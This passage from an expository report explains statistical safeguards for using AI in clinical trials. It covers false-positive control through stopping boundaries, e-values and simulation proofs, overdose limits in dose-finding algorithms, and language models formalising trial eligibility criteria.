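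The protection also depends on the score staying fixed. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) recommends checking whether an AI-derived covariate introduces hidden dependencies. This would happen if developers retrained the model on the trial's own outcomes, because the score could then reflect how patients responded to the drug.

European regulators told industry statisticians at a meeting in May 2026 that few companies had used such scores in applications, according to slides from EFSPI (2026), the European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry. EFSPI reports in a separate document that EMA's draft workplan for 2026 includes questions and answers on the subject.

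### Replacing control patients with predictions

The same model can also replace the control group. The company then gives every patient the drug and compares each patient's outcome with the outcome the model predicts without it. Randomisation no longer removes the bias of this comparison, which Yang gives as the average difference between the predicted outcome and the outcome these patients would have had without the drug.

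Suppose a drug does nothing. Patients improve by 5 points under current care, but the model predicts 4 because it learned from older records, so the drug appears to add one point. If outcomes vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 10 points, the one-sided false-positive rate is 17% with 100 patients, 52% with 400 and 89% with 1,000. The rate rises with trial size because a larger trial measures the false effect more precisely. In a randomised trial, a prediction that is one point too low for everyone cancels out when the groups are compared.

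Good accuracy on old data doesn't rule out this bias, and a trial without control patients contains no data that could reveal it. Using predictions to supplement a smaller control group only reduces the bias. If predicted patients make up half of the control average, half a point of the false effect remains. PROCOVA's developer told EMA that methods that borrow historical data usually increase a trial's power but can't strictly control the Type I error.

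### Stopping boundaries

Researchers can still analyze a trial's data several times if they raise the threshold for success. This is called a group-sequential design. The table compares four rules for a trial with one analysis halfway through and one at the end.

| Rule | Threshold for Z halfway | Threshold for Z at the end | Total two-sided error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | 1.96 | 8.3% |
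| 2.5% for each look | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.3% |
| Pocock | 2.18 | 2.18 | 5% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 2.80 | 1.98 | 5% |

Splitting the 5% equally is the easiest rule to prove valid, because the probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the probabilities at the two looks. But it ignores the correlation between the looks, so it leaves some of the permitted error unused. The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries account for that correlation. O'Brien–Fleming sets a very strict threshold for early success and leaves the final threshold almost unchanged, which fits the expectation in E20 that a trial should stop early only for highly persuasive results.

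An AI system could advise on whether to stop a trial without affecting these bounds, provided that the trial plan fixes the boundaries and the company claims success only when Z crosses one. Advice to stop because the drug seems not to work is also safe, since ending a trial without claiming success can't produce a false positive. E20 recommends that such futility rules be non-binding, which means the thresholds for success must still control the false-positive rate if the company ignores the advice and continues the trial.

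### Bets that allow stopping at any time

Group-sequential boundaries usually need a plan for the number and timing of looks at the data, but e-values don't. An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the treatment has no effect. It works like the capital of a gambler who starts with €1 and can only place bets that are fair if the treatment has no effect.

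Suppose patients enter in pairs, and a coin toss decides which of the two gets the drug. We ignore pairs in which both patients recover or neither does. In the remaining pairs, if the drug has no effect, the patient who recovers is equally likely to be the treated one or the other. Before each pair, the gambler bets a fraction λ of the capital on the treated patient. The capital is multiplied by 1 + λ after a win and by 1 − λ after a loss, so its expected value stays the same:

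½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits the chance that the capital ever reaches a given level:

P(capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α at 2.5%, investigators can declare the trial a success as soon as the capital reaches €40, no matter how often anyone has looked at the data. The proof is the same as for the supermartingale certificates for voltage control, except that the event is the capital reaching €40 rather than the voltage reaching an unsafe level.

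A neural network could use all the earlier results to choose λ for each pair, and it could also decide when to stop. The bound holds for any network, as long as it places each bet before the outcome is known and the coin toss remains fair. A network that bets badly loses capital and may miss an effective drug, but it can't push the false-positive rate above 2.5%.

This freedom reduces the test's power somewhat. If the treated patient is the one who recovers in 70% of the pairs that count, the best λ is 0.4, and the capital takes about 47 pairs on average to reach €40. After exactly 47 pairs, the capital is at least €40 only if the treated patient recovered in at least 33 of them. A conventional test planned for 47 pairs and a single look would need 31.

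Some trials instead adjust the odds of random assignment so that more patients get the treatment that seems to be doing better. Tests designed for large samples can then produce too many false positives in small ones. *A computational method for type I error rate control* (2025) includes a case with 50 patients and a true success rate of 30% for both treatments. Under one allocation rule, a large-sample test had a false-positive rate of 6.4%, while an exact test kept it at 4.5%. The exact test had less power to detect a real improvement from 30% to 60% (53.5%, compared with 62.4%).

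### Proof by simulation

Many designs are too complicated for either approach. A trial might compare three drugs with one control group, drop the weakest drug along the way and use a Bayesian model to share information between groups. Researchers can simulate such a trial many times on a computer. They assume a true recovery rate for each group, generate simulated patients, apply the design and count how often a drug that is no better than the control passes.

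Ordinary simulations cover only the recovery rates that someone chose to try, but regulators want the limit on false positives to hold in the worst case. *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (Yang, Thompson and Sklar, 2022) gives several reasons for this demand, including a financial one. If a trial costs €50 million and an approval is worth €1 billion, testing a useless drug at a false-positive rate of 2.5% brings in €25 million on average, which is less than the trial costs. At 10% it brings in €100 million, so a company could profit from testing drugs it doesn't believe in.

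Their method fills the gaps between simulated points. A small change in the true recovery rates has only a limited effect on the probability of any set of possible results. It therefore has a limited effect on the false-positive rate too, whatever the design does with those results. Yang and colleagues call the limit the Tilt-Bound. For a result that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, moving the mean by v raises a false-positive rate of a to at most

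exp(−(√ln(1/a) − v/√2)²),

provided v is not too large. For example, a test with a threshold of 1.96 has a false-positive rate of 1.36% when the true mean is −0.25. From that one number, the formula gives a bound of 2.73% for a mean of zero, where the true rate is 2.5%. Pinsker's inequality, an older general result, would give 13.9%.

The program divides the range of recovery rates into small tiles, simulates the trial at one point in each tile and uses the Tilt-Bound to cover the rest of the tile. It can then set the trial's threshold so that the bound meets the target. At each simulated point, it ranks the test results and picks a threshold by counting, as with the pharmacy's conformal safety margin. It applies the strictest threshold from any tile to the whole trial. The 2.5% limit holds on average over the randomness of the simulations, even when there are few of them, though the threshold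 is then stricter than necessary.

Yang and colleagues tried the method on two designs with four unknown recovery rates each. The first tests one treatment on four groups of 35 patients and shares information between the groups. Analyzing it took 7.34 trillion simulations and four hours on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. The bound on the false-positive rate was low where the treatment was ineffective in every group, the case statisticians had used to tune a similar design. For some other combinations of recovery rates, the bound rose as high as 60%, because strong results in one group made the model overestimate recovery rates in the others.

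An official at the FDA suggested the second design, which has three drugs, a control group and up to 800 patients. The trial can drop drugs or stop at several interim analyses. Dividing the whole range as finely as the most sensitive regions required would have produced 281 trillion tiles. The program used larger tiles where false positives were rare, which cut the number to 38.6 million. It finished 960 billion simulations in five days on one V100 GPU. The guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate was 2.5%, and the researchers estimate that the true worst case is about 2.3%.

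That guarantee covers recovery rates between about 27% and 73%. If one drug's recovery rate falls below this range, the false-positive rate for the others can reach about 3.1%. The worst case inside the range also involved one very poor drug, which made the model share less information between groups. Simulating only the obvious case, in which all three drugs equal the control, would have missed this worst case.

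Four unknown parameters is about the limit so far. The 281 trillion tiles come from dividing each parameter's range into 4,096 parts, so a fifth parameter would multiply the number of tiles by 4,096. Using larger tiles in less sensitive regions reduces the computation, but it still grows quickly with each added parameter. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) also proves Type I error control for some adaptive experiments, but at least one of its proofs relies on the limit as the experiment becomes very large.

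The method is attractive for AI because the complexity of the decision rule has little effect on the number of simulations needed. Yang and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that it could calibrate a trial in which a neural network sets the randomisation probabilities or decides when to stop. The network would have to run in every simulated trial. If it needed one millisecond per trial, 960 billion trials would take 30 years on a single processor. The network also could not be changed afterwards, because the proof covers only the simulated version.

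The proof assumes that the statistical model of the patients is correct, and an adaptive trial can make small errors in that model matter. Suppose a drug does nothing, but the recovery rate rises from 40% to 60% halfway through the trial because hospitals get better at treating the disease. The first 100 patients are split evenly between the drug and the control. The AI system then assigns 80 of the next 100 to the drug. Overall, 52% of the drug group and 46% of the control group recover, because more of the drug group arrived late. A model with one constant recovery rate per group doesn't account for the change over time. Comparing only patients from the same period would avoid this problem.

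### Which claims have a proof

A trial plan may combine a dozen such results, and a reader can't easily tell which ones have been proved for that design. *StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) presents a programming language for writing down a trial's design and statistical claims. The program first checks that the parts fit together. On request, it tries to prove the claims in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. It gives each claim one of four grades.

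| Grade | Support for the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Lean has checked a proof | Fisher's test on two groups of 50 patients has a Type I error of at most 5% |
| Conditional | Lean has checked how the parts combine, assuming a bound for each part | The full sequence of tests in a lung disease trial |
| Cited | A published result fits the declared design | The individual regression tests in that trial |
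| Declared | The author asserts it | The same trial, entered with tests that the author vouches for |

If the user changes the Fisher example so that the trial may stop at an unspecified, data-dependent point, the claim is no longer proven. StatClaim then reports that the stopping rule needs a justification and that the lack of one isn't evidence of a higher error rate.

Manathunga tested the program on 102 two-stage designs that Richard Simon published in 1989 for small, early cancer trials. In one of them, nine patients receive the drug, and the trial stops if none responds. Otherwise 15 more patients join, and the drug passes if at least three of the 24 respond. If the true response rate is 5%, the drug passes 9.3% of the time, below the design's 10% limit. Lean verified the error and power bounds of all 102 designs.

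The main tests in AERISTO, the lung disease trial of about 1,000 patients, use regression models for which StatClaim has no formal proofs, so the weakest grade in the file is "cited". For interim analyses, the program only adds up the error assigned to each look, as the second rule in the boundary table does, and it assumes the bound for each look without proving it.

Every proof comes with files that let another person rerun the check. That person must still trust Lean, the definitions and the code that translates the design into a mathematical statement, and someone must confirm that the design in the file matches the trial protocol. *KAPPA* (2026) uses language-model agents and Lean to check the proofs in statistics papers. It marks a result as conditional if it depends on unproved inputs, even after a person has checked those inputs. Such tools might eventually prove some of the results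 that are now only cited.

### What regulators accept

In 2009, panellists at a forum co-hosted by the FDA repeated the view that simulation can't prove control of the Type I error rate. The FDA's position has softened since then. Yang and colleagues quote its 2019 guidance on adaptive designs, which describes simulating a grid of plausible values and arguing from all the evidence that the maximum Type I error rate probably stays within the limit. The guidance doesn't define how much evidence is enough. In three of five case studies from an FDA programme for complex designs, regulators asked for more simulations or scenarios.

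Under the stricter EMA position described in a 2018 account, a company would need a special reason to use a design whose Type I error can be controlled only through simulation, particularly if a design with an analytical proof was available. Proof by simulation doesn't fit clearly into either category, because it combines simulation at grid points with an analytical bound between them.

E20 states that some properties of a trial design can only be evaluated by simulation, and that companies should plan, conduct and report those simulations carefully. Its principles apply to both Bayesian and conventional methods, and it says that adaptations in confirmatory trials should be few and simple. ICH members endorsed the draft in June 2025. EMA collected comments for the working group, and in August 2026 its page *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* still included a request for further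 Bayesian examples.

Bayesian methods are harder to keep within a fixed false-positive limit when they borrow data from earlier trials. Suppose a trial with 400 patients also counts the results of an earlier trial with 100, which found a benefit of two standard errors. If the company claims success when the probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5%, a drug with no benefit passes 11.7% of the time instead of 2.5%. Someone who trusts the earlier trial might accept this, since the drug already had evidence in its favour. But if the earlier result was a fluke, the new trial is much more likely to repeat the mistake than if it were analysed alone.

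In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on using Bayesian methods for a trial's main conclusion, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). It covers borrowed data, criteria for success and how to evaluate a design's error rates. FDA staff expect these methods to be especially useful for rare diseases and children, where there are few patients to recruit. The guidance is non-binding and still marked as not for implementation.

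In 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI that ties the evidence a model needs to its context of use. Yang explains that this depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. A trial that uses a PROCOVA score relies little on the model, because its conclusion rests on randomisation and real outcomes. When predictions replace a control group in an application for approval, the decision relies heavily on the model and a wrong decision would be serious. The draft doesn't endorse any particular use of predicted patients, and neither do the principles for AI in drug development that the FDA and EMA issued jointly in 2026.

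### Measurement, missing data and harm

A trial designed to limit its false-positive rate to 2.5% can have a much higher rate if its data are biased. Suppose each group has 200 patients and half of them recover, with or without the drug. In the drug group, 20 of the patients who don't recover leave the trial because of side effects. If the analyst excludes them, the recovery rate is 100 out of 180, or 56%, in the drug group and 50% in the control group. The one-sided false-positive rate is then about 19%. Stopping boundaries and e-values don't correct this, because the analyst is no longer comparing the groups that randomisation created.

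Biased measurement has a similar effect. Doctors who know which patients received the drug may rate them more favourably. Adaptive trials can leak this information even when nobody announces it. E20 describes a trial that changes its size according to the interim effect, so anyone who knows the rule and the new size can work out that effect. The guideline suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, so that each reveals less. An AI system that adjusts the trial after every patient would reveal more, unless the company hides the adjustments from doctors and patients.

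The Type I error limit also doesn't cover harm to patients. Stopping a trial early because a drug works leaves less time to discover its side effects. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that no such reaction will occur in a trial that treats 1,000 patients. If the trial stops after 300, the chance is 74%. Under E20, interim analyses should therefore come late enough for a proper assessment of safety. Early trials that raise the dose step by step can also overdose patients, so they need a separate limit on that risk.

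## Limits on overdose in dose-finding trials

The first trial of a new cancer drug in people tests how much of it patients can tolerate. Such a trial may treat a few dozen patients, often three at a time, and an algorithm can recommend each new group's dose from the reactions so far. If the doctors follow every recommendation, this is a control problem like those on a power grid. However, the algorithm can learn only from these few patients, and a wrong dose can injure any of them.

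The harm in these trials is a severe side effect, called a dose-limiting toxicity. Investigators look for the maximum tolerated dose, at which the share of patients with a severe reaction reaches a chosen target. *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (O'Quigley and Conaway, 2010) gives 20%, 25% and 33% as common targets. These are far higher than any failure rate in industrial standards, because the patients usually have advanced cancer and have run out of standard treatments. An overdose here means any dose above the maximum tolerated dose, whether or not the patient reacts, so a trial with a 33% target can cause severe reactions in a third of its patients without overdosing any of them.

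### Three ways to choose the next dose

Under the 3+3 rule, three patients receive the lowest dose. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get the next dose up. If one does, three more get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of those three has a severe reaction. Two severe reactions at a dose end the escalation, and the trial recommends the dose below. A dose that causes severe reactions in half of patients still has a 17% chance of passing. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of trials from 2020 to 2022, found that 74% of them used the 3+3 rule, down from 88% in an earlier review.

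The continual reassessment method (CRM) uses a model that links the doses, so a reaction at one dose changes the estimates for all of them. Suppose doctors guess that five doses cause severe reactions in 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 50% of patients. In the original version, the model raises every guess to the same power a, which starts at 1. With a target of 20%, the first patient gets the third dose. If reactions then lower the estimate of a to 0.7, the estimated rates become 12%, 20%, 32%, 48% and 62%, and the next patient gets the second dose. The method always picks the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target, even if that dose's true rate is probably above the target.

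Escalation with overdose control (EWOC), which Babb, Rogatko and Zacks introduced in 1998, limits that probability. *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) explains that the algorithm calculates a probability distribution for the maximum tolerated dose and picks a dose with a set probability of exceeding that maximum. *Pharmacokinetic Measurements in Dose Finding Model Guided by Escalation with Overdose Control* (2024) sets this probability at the common value of 25%. Like the critical fractile in stock ordering, this value depends on the relative weight of two errors, and 25% means that exceeding the maximum counts as three times as bad as falling short by the same amount.

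A 1999 trial of the drug R115777 in Philadelphia used EWOC to choose doses between 60 and 600 mg per square metre of body surface. After 33 patients, the algorithm recommended 328 mg per square metre, but the 95% interval for the maximum tolerated dose was still 160.5 to 536.1. During the trial, the investigators had also raised the permitted overdose probability from 30% to 50%, so the last dose was as likely as not to be too high.

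### The 25% check by hand

A simpler version of the check evaluates each dose separately. Let p be the probability that a patient on this dose has a severe reaction, and suppose every value of p is equally likely before the trial (a uniform prior). After x severe reactions in n patients, p has a Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) distribution. The check allows the dose if the probability that p exceeds 33% is at most 25%.

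With no reactions in three patients, that probability is

0.67⁴ = 0.20,

so the check allows the dose. With one reaction in six patients, it is

0.67⁷ + 7 × 0.33 × 0.67⁶ = 0.27,

and the check refuses it. The 3+3 rule would go up to the next dose after the same result.

A different prior can reverse a decision this close, and six patients are too few to show which prior is right. A Beta(a, b) prior has the same effect as adding a + b imaginary patients, a of whom reacted. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so it turns one reaction in six into two in eight. *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025) uses a Beta(0.05, 0.05) prior for its safety rule, which adds only a tenth of a patient. The probability then falls from 0.27 to about 0.14, and the dose passes. Under a Beta(2, 2) prior, even the dose with no reactions in three patients would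 fail, with a probability of 0.36.

Under the uniform prior, an untested dose also has a 67% chance of being too toxic, so a trial that used this check from the beginning could never start. *An information-theoretic approach for selecting arms in clinical trials* (2017) solves this by setting the limit on that chance at 100% initially and lowering it to 30% or less as patients enrol. CRM and EWOC instead use their models to estimate the toxicity of higher doses from results at lower ones.

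The decision then depends on the model as well as the prior. *Integration of Efficacy Biomarkers Together with Toxicity Endpoints* (2023) finds that the 25% limit can be too conservative if the toxicity model has an extra random term. O'Quigley and Conaway warn that a simple prior intended for trials with up to six doses has produced "alarming" behaviour in more complicated trials.

### What the 25% does and doesn't limit

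The figure of 0.20 for no reactions in three patients is a posterior probability. If true reaction rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, 20% of the doses with this result would be too toxic. The figure does not measure how often a particular toxic dose would pass the check.

Researchers usually estimate how often a safety check allows an overly toxic dose by simulating many trials. If the true rate of severe reactions is 50%, three patients in a row avoid one in 12.5% of trials, and the check allows the dose each time. A worst-case bound has to cover every rate above the 33% limit. The check fails most often when the rate is just over that limit, allowing the dose in about 0.67³, or 30%, of trials. For the same decision, the posterior probability of an overdose is therefore 20%, while the frequency of error is 12.5% at a true rate of 50% and 30% in the worst case.

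A trial would need eight patients without a severe reaction to bring the worst case below 5%. A good dose with a true severe-reaction rate of 20% would pass that test only 17% of the time.

With several doses, the worst case is much harder to bound. Suppose 100 patients have taken a low dose without a severe reaction. If we assume only that toxicity rises with the dose, the next higher dose could still injure everyone who takes it. No algorithm can bound the risk to the first patient on a new dose without assuming something about how steeply toxicity rises.

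Tighiouart and Rogatko show that EWOC keeps the posterior probability of an overdose within the chosen limit for each new patient. With a limit of 25%, at most 25% of patients would therefore be overdosed on average if true toxicity curves were distributed as the prior assumes. Tighiouart and Rogatko also cite a proof that, if the model is correct, the recommended dose approaches the true maximum tolerated dose as the number of patients grows indefinitely.

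In *Convergence of Nonparametric Long-Memory Dose-Finding Designs*, Oron, Azriel and Hoff (2009) prove a similar long-run result without assuming a specific toxicity model. Their interval designs settle on the maximum tolerated dose if it is the only dose whose reaction rate lies in a preset interval around the target. Neither result limits the number of overdoses before the design settles.

Evidence about how often overdoses occur comes from simulations of chosen scenarios. The simulation proofs used for false positives could in principle cover every combination of reaction rates within a range. But a trial with six doses has six unknown rates, and those proofs have so far worked for only about four.

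### Bandits that have to try toxic doses

*Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents SEEDA, a bandit algorithm that looks for the most effective dose among those that are probably safe. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. The paper proves that, with high probability, the average reaction rate of the doses given exceeds the limit by at most a small margin. This guarantee holds for every toxicity curve in a family with one unknown parameter, so it is the closest of these results to a worst-case bound.

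However, a trial can meet a limit on the average reaction rate and still overdose patients. If half of the patients get a dose with a 60% reaction rate and the other half get one with a 5% rate, the average is 32.5%, which meets a limit of 35%.

SEEDA also begins by trying every dose once, including the most toxic. In the researchers' first scenario, the highest dose causes severe reactions in 60% of patients. If three people receive it, the chance that at least one has a severe reaction is 94%. Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) state in *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants* that methods with such an opening round "cannot be used in practice".

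In that scenario, SEEDA gave 17% of patients an unsafe dose, compared with 23% under the 3+3 rule and 63% under CRM. But each simulated trial had 900 patients, so the opening round hardly affected the average. In a trial with 36 patients in groups of three, the opening round would take up half of the trial, and its two unsafe doses alone would account for 17% of patients. The comparison with CRM is also misleading, because CRM looks for the dose with a reaction rate closest to the 35% limit. The nearest doses had rates of 20% and 45%, so CRM looks for the one at 45%, which the study counts as unsafe.

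Chien and colleagues' algorithm, SAFE-T, starts at the lowest dose and never goes up more than one level at a time. It is designed to keep the probability that anyone gets an unsafe dose below a chosen limit, which it divides among the patients. With a limit of 5% and 48 patients, a dose can be given only if its posterior probability of being too toxic is at most about 0.1%, whereas EWOC usually permits 25%. With the uniform prior from the worked example, meeting the 0.1% limit would take 17 patients without a severe reaction. SAFE-T can meet it with fewer because its model shares information between doses.

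The theorem behind SAFE-T assumes that the true toxicity curves come from the algorithm's prior, an assumption nobody can check for a new drug. Chien and colleagues tested SAFE-T on 18 invented scenarios with 51 patients each, using curves that did not come from the prior. It had the fewest unsafe doses, or about as few as the best alternative, in 16 of them. In four other scenarios, where SAFE-T could choose any dose in a range, the share of patients who received an unsafe dose ranged from 0% to 26% across subgroups.

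### Reinforcement learning

Developers can train a neural network on simulated trials and penalise it for severe reactions, instead of programming a safety rule. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, Yuan (2026) trained one network for trials with 4, 6, 8 or 10 doses. After every three patients, the network lowers, keeps or raises the dose. A fixed statistical rule is used to make the final recommendation.

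Yuan tested the network on 5,000 new scenarios from the same distribution as the training scenarios. The table compares the network with CRM and three designs that use preset decision rules (BOIN, i3+3 and mTPI-2). The ranges for the network cover results from two training settings, each averaged over five training runs.

| Design | Patients on unsafe doses | Trials with the right final decision | Trials stopped although a safe dose existed |
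|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a penalty for severe reactions | 17.7–19.1% | 56.1–56.8% | 2.1–3.5% |
| Network without the penalty | 31.6–35.8% | 59.5–60.5% | 0.4–0.8% |
| The four standard designs | 27.1–29.3% | 58.8–59.6% | 0.7–0.8% |

In a trial with 36 patients, the penalty would reduce the expected number of overdosed patients from 10 with a standard design to about 7. However, about three more trials in every 100 would end with the wrong decision.

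Yuan calls the penalty a soft constraint rather than a formal guarantee. The network loses 0.05 points for each severe reaction, and a right final decision scores two points more than a wrong one. Forty severe reactions lower the score as much as one wrong decision, although the largest trials have only 60 patients. No separate overdose rule can block the network's choice. Adding the 25% check as a runtime monitor would limit the posterior probability of an overdose whatever the network recommends, but it would probably change the results in the table.

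None of these three studies treated real patients. Earlier trials with FDA approval had used EWOC, but in June 2012 the FDA rejected a proposal to use it and required a variant of the 3+3 approach, according to *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015). The paper's simulations favour EWOC, which Rogatko helped to invent. The FDA has since accepted some newer designs, and in 2021 it designated BOIN as fit for purpose.

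### Language models that choose the design

A language model could advise on which of these designs to use. In *TrialDesignBench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose designs for 617 early cancer trials and compared the answers with a reference based on experts' rules. With only basic information about each trial, the models averaged 0.23 in balanced accuracy, which weights each class of design equally. When the models were also given details of the trial, experts' judgements about it and the experts' decision procedure, the score rose to 0.73. These scores measure agreement with experts, so they don't bound how many patients a poor choice would injure.

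Most of the models' mistakes in the decision procedure were about late side effects. Such mistakes can lead to a design that treats a patient as safe before a reaction has had time to appear.

### Side effects that appear late

Doctors usually watch each patient for one treatment cycle of three to six weeks before changing the dose. Suppose a dose causes severe reactions in 40% of patients, but half of those reactions appear after the next dosing decision. The algorithm then receives data that reflect a rate of only 20%. The chance that three patients all show no severe reaction before the decision is 51%, compared with 22% if every reaction appeared in time.

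Waiting longer would solve this problem, but 12 groups with a six-week wait after each would take almost a year and a half. Time-to-event designs give partial weight to patients who are still under observation. If three patients are halfway through the observation period without a reaction and each counts as half a patient, the uniform prior gives a probability of 0.37 that the dose is too toxic. The dose then fails the 25% check, which it would have passed if all three had finished without a reaction. Counting a patient as half is reasonable only if reactions are about as likely in the first half of the period as in the second.

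Neither Yuan's network nor SAFE-T handles delayed reactions. Both also record each outcome as a yes or no, so a reversible reaction counts as much as a death. *Retrospective analysis of a fatal dose-finding trial* (2020) instead models the severity of each patient's reactions. Using only data from before the last group of patients, it estimates that each patient in that group faced a risk of death above 16%, even at the group's starting dose. The estimate depends on a model built after the trial, but it shows that a yes-or-no count can miss a high risk of death.

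### Protecting patients and finding a useful dose

A trial can avoid overdoses by staying at low doses, but its patients may get no benefit, and the dose it recommends may be too low for later patients. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* compared seven designs in 15 simulated scenarios. A logistic model with the 25% overdose limit tended to stop escalating early and often missed the right dose. Cautious designs can also fail to protect patients. In a review of 84 real trials, *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* found that 3+3 trials gave an average of nine patients per trial a dose above the maximum, compared with four in trials using a modified CRM. Only six trials used the modified CRM, so the comparison is weak.

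Some newer algorithms let investigators choose how cautious to be. In *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025), the algorithm prefers doses whose safety is still uncertain, because it learns most from them. If q is the probability that a dose is safe, its score is

qʳ × min(q, 1 − q).

When r = 0, a dose that is 70% likely to be safe scores the same as one that is 30% likely to be safe, but when r = 2, the safer dose scores more than five times as high. Investigators must choose r before the trial. A higher r makes overdoses less likely but doesn't cap their probability.

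The conflict between safety and benefit is smaller when a drug's benefit levels off at higher doses. In the first scenario used by Shen and colleagues, the top four doses all help 60% of patients, while the rate of severe reactions rises from 15% to 60%. The lowest of the four is therefore the best choice, even though the maximum tolerated dose is higher. A version of SEEDA that assumes such a plateau recommended that dose in 87% of simulated trials, compared with 47% for the ordinary version. The FDA's Project Optimus encourages cancer trials to look for the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm instead of the highest tolerable one. However, measuring benefit can take months or years, while researchers have to choose new doses every few weeks.

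## Turning a trial protocol into a formal specification

A trial's protocol must also state who may take part. Criteria such as "adequate kidney function" and "no recent heart attack" keep out patients whom the drug is likely to injure. A verifier can prove that a screening program applies a formula correctly to every possible patient, but someone first has to turn the doctors' words into that formula. If the formula doesn't mean what the doctors meant, the wrong patients join the trial even though the proof is correct. This is a specification error, which counts toward δ in the inequality P(H) ≤ ε + δ.

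*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the same problem in software, where AI systems now write code from short requests. A request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. Lahiri argues that translating such requests into checkable specifications is the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code, because only the user can say whether a specification is right.

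### Two readings of "adequate kidney function"

Suppose a protocol requires kidneys that filter at least 50 millilitres of blood per minute (mL/min). Measuring this directly is impractical, so doctors estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The older Cockcroft–Gault formula, as Tufts Medicine's *estimating equations* gives it, is

(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine),

multiplied by 0.85 for women. The newer formula, in the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)*, doesn't use weight. For creatinine above a reference level κ, which is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, it is

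142 × (creatinine/κ)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^age,

multiplied by 1.012 for women. Both formulas are reasonable readings of the criterion, but they can admit different patients.

| Patient | Cockcroft–Gault | CKD-EPI |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 75, 50 kg, creatinine 0.9 mg/dL | 43, excluded | 67, admitted |
| Man of 60, 110 kg, creatinine 1.7 mg/dL | 72, admitted | 46, excluded |

Part of the man's difference comes from units, since CKD-EPI scales its result to a standard body size and Cockcroft–Gault does not.

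Real protocols vary in the same way. *Heterogeneity in Methods of Estimating Kidney Function for Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility* (Karol, Paredes and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 231 late-stage cancer trials and found no uniform guideline for estimating kidney function. The most common equation was Cockcroft–Gault, but 15% of the trials used the creatinine level alone, which professional societies advise against.

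The choice of formula can affect many patients. In *Impact of different renal function equations on direct oral anticoagulant concentrations*, 47.2% of about 500 people taking blood thinners fell below 50 by Cockcroft–Gault and 24.8% by CKD-EPI. Neither formula is always the more cautious one, since *Renal Function–Guided Valganciclovir Dosing and Ganciclovir Exposure Variability* simulated patients on an antiviral drug and found that CKD-EPI mostly gave the lower category. The formulas can also agree overall but differ within an age group. In *CKD-EPI and Cockcroft-Gault Equations Identify Similar Candidates for Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy*, 70% of 126 bladder cancer patients qualified for a drug under one formula and 71% under the other, but among the 24 patients over 80, the figures were 25% and 50%.

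"No recent heart attack" is no easier to formalize. Suppose "recent" means within 182 days, and a patient had a heart attack 175 days before signing the consent form and takes the first dose two weeks after signing. The patient is excluded if the trial counts back from consent, but admitted if it counts back from the first dose. A record may also mention no heart attack only because nobody asked.

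Experts working from the same text disagree too. In *Reproducible variability*, Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues asked nine research teams to rebuild the patient group of a published observational study from its description. On average, the teams matched the original on four of ten criteria. The original group had 6,196 patients, while the teams' groups ranged from 2,159 to 63,619.

### Two language models and one verifier

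Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested whether two language models would formalise the same criteria in the same way. The sample was 96 documents from Chia, a public collection of eligibility criteria from registered trials. The check used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For each document:

1. A model called the Specifier reads the text literally and lists its numerical conditions, such as age ≥ 18.
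2. A second model, the Implementer, reads the same text for its clinical intent and makes its own list.
3. The Specifier's conditions become the formal specification.
4. The Implementer sees the names and types of the variables in the specification, but not the thresholds, and writes a screening program from its own list.
5. Dafny checks whether the program and the specification give the same answer for every possible patient.

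The models had to work independently. In an earlier version, both received the same list of extracted facts, and 50 of 52 documents passed at the first attempt. That result was not evidence that the text had been read correctly, because the models could not disagree about it.

The table gives the results of the redesigned test, which allowed one attempt per document and left out technical failures. A gap means that one model missed conditions the other found, but their outputs did not contradict each other.

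| Specifier and Implementer | Documents compared | Verified | Gap | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini for both | 91 | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini | 83 | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano | 91 | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini | 96 | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

Some contradictions were small, such as "over 18" against "18 or over", which matters only for patients who are exactly 18. Others were serious, as when one model required a trial's patients to be at least 18 and the other required them to be under 18. Longer criteria passed less often. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, 79% of documents with one to three conditions passed, but only two of the 13 with eight or more did.

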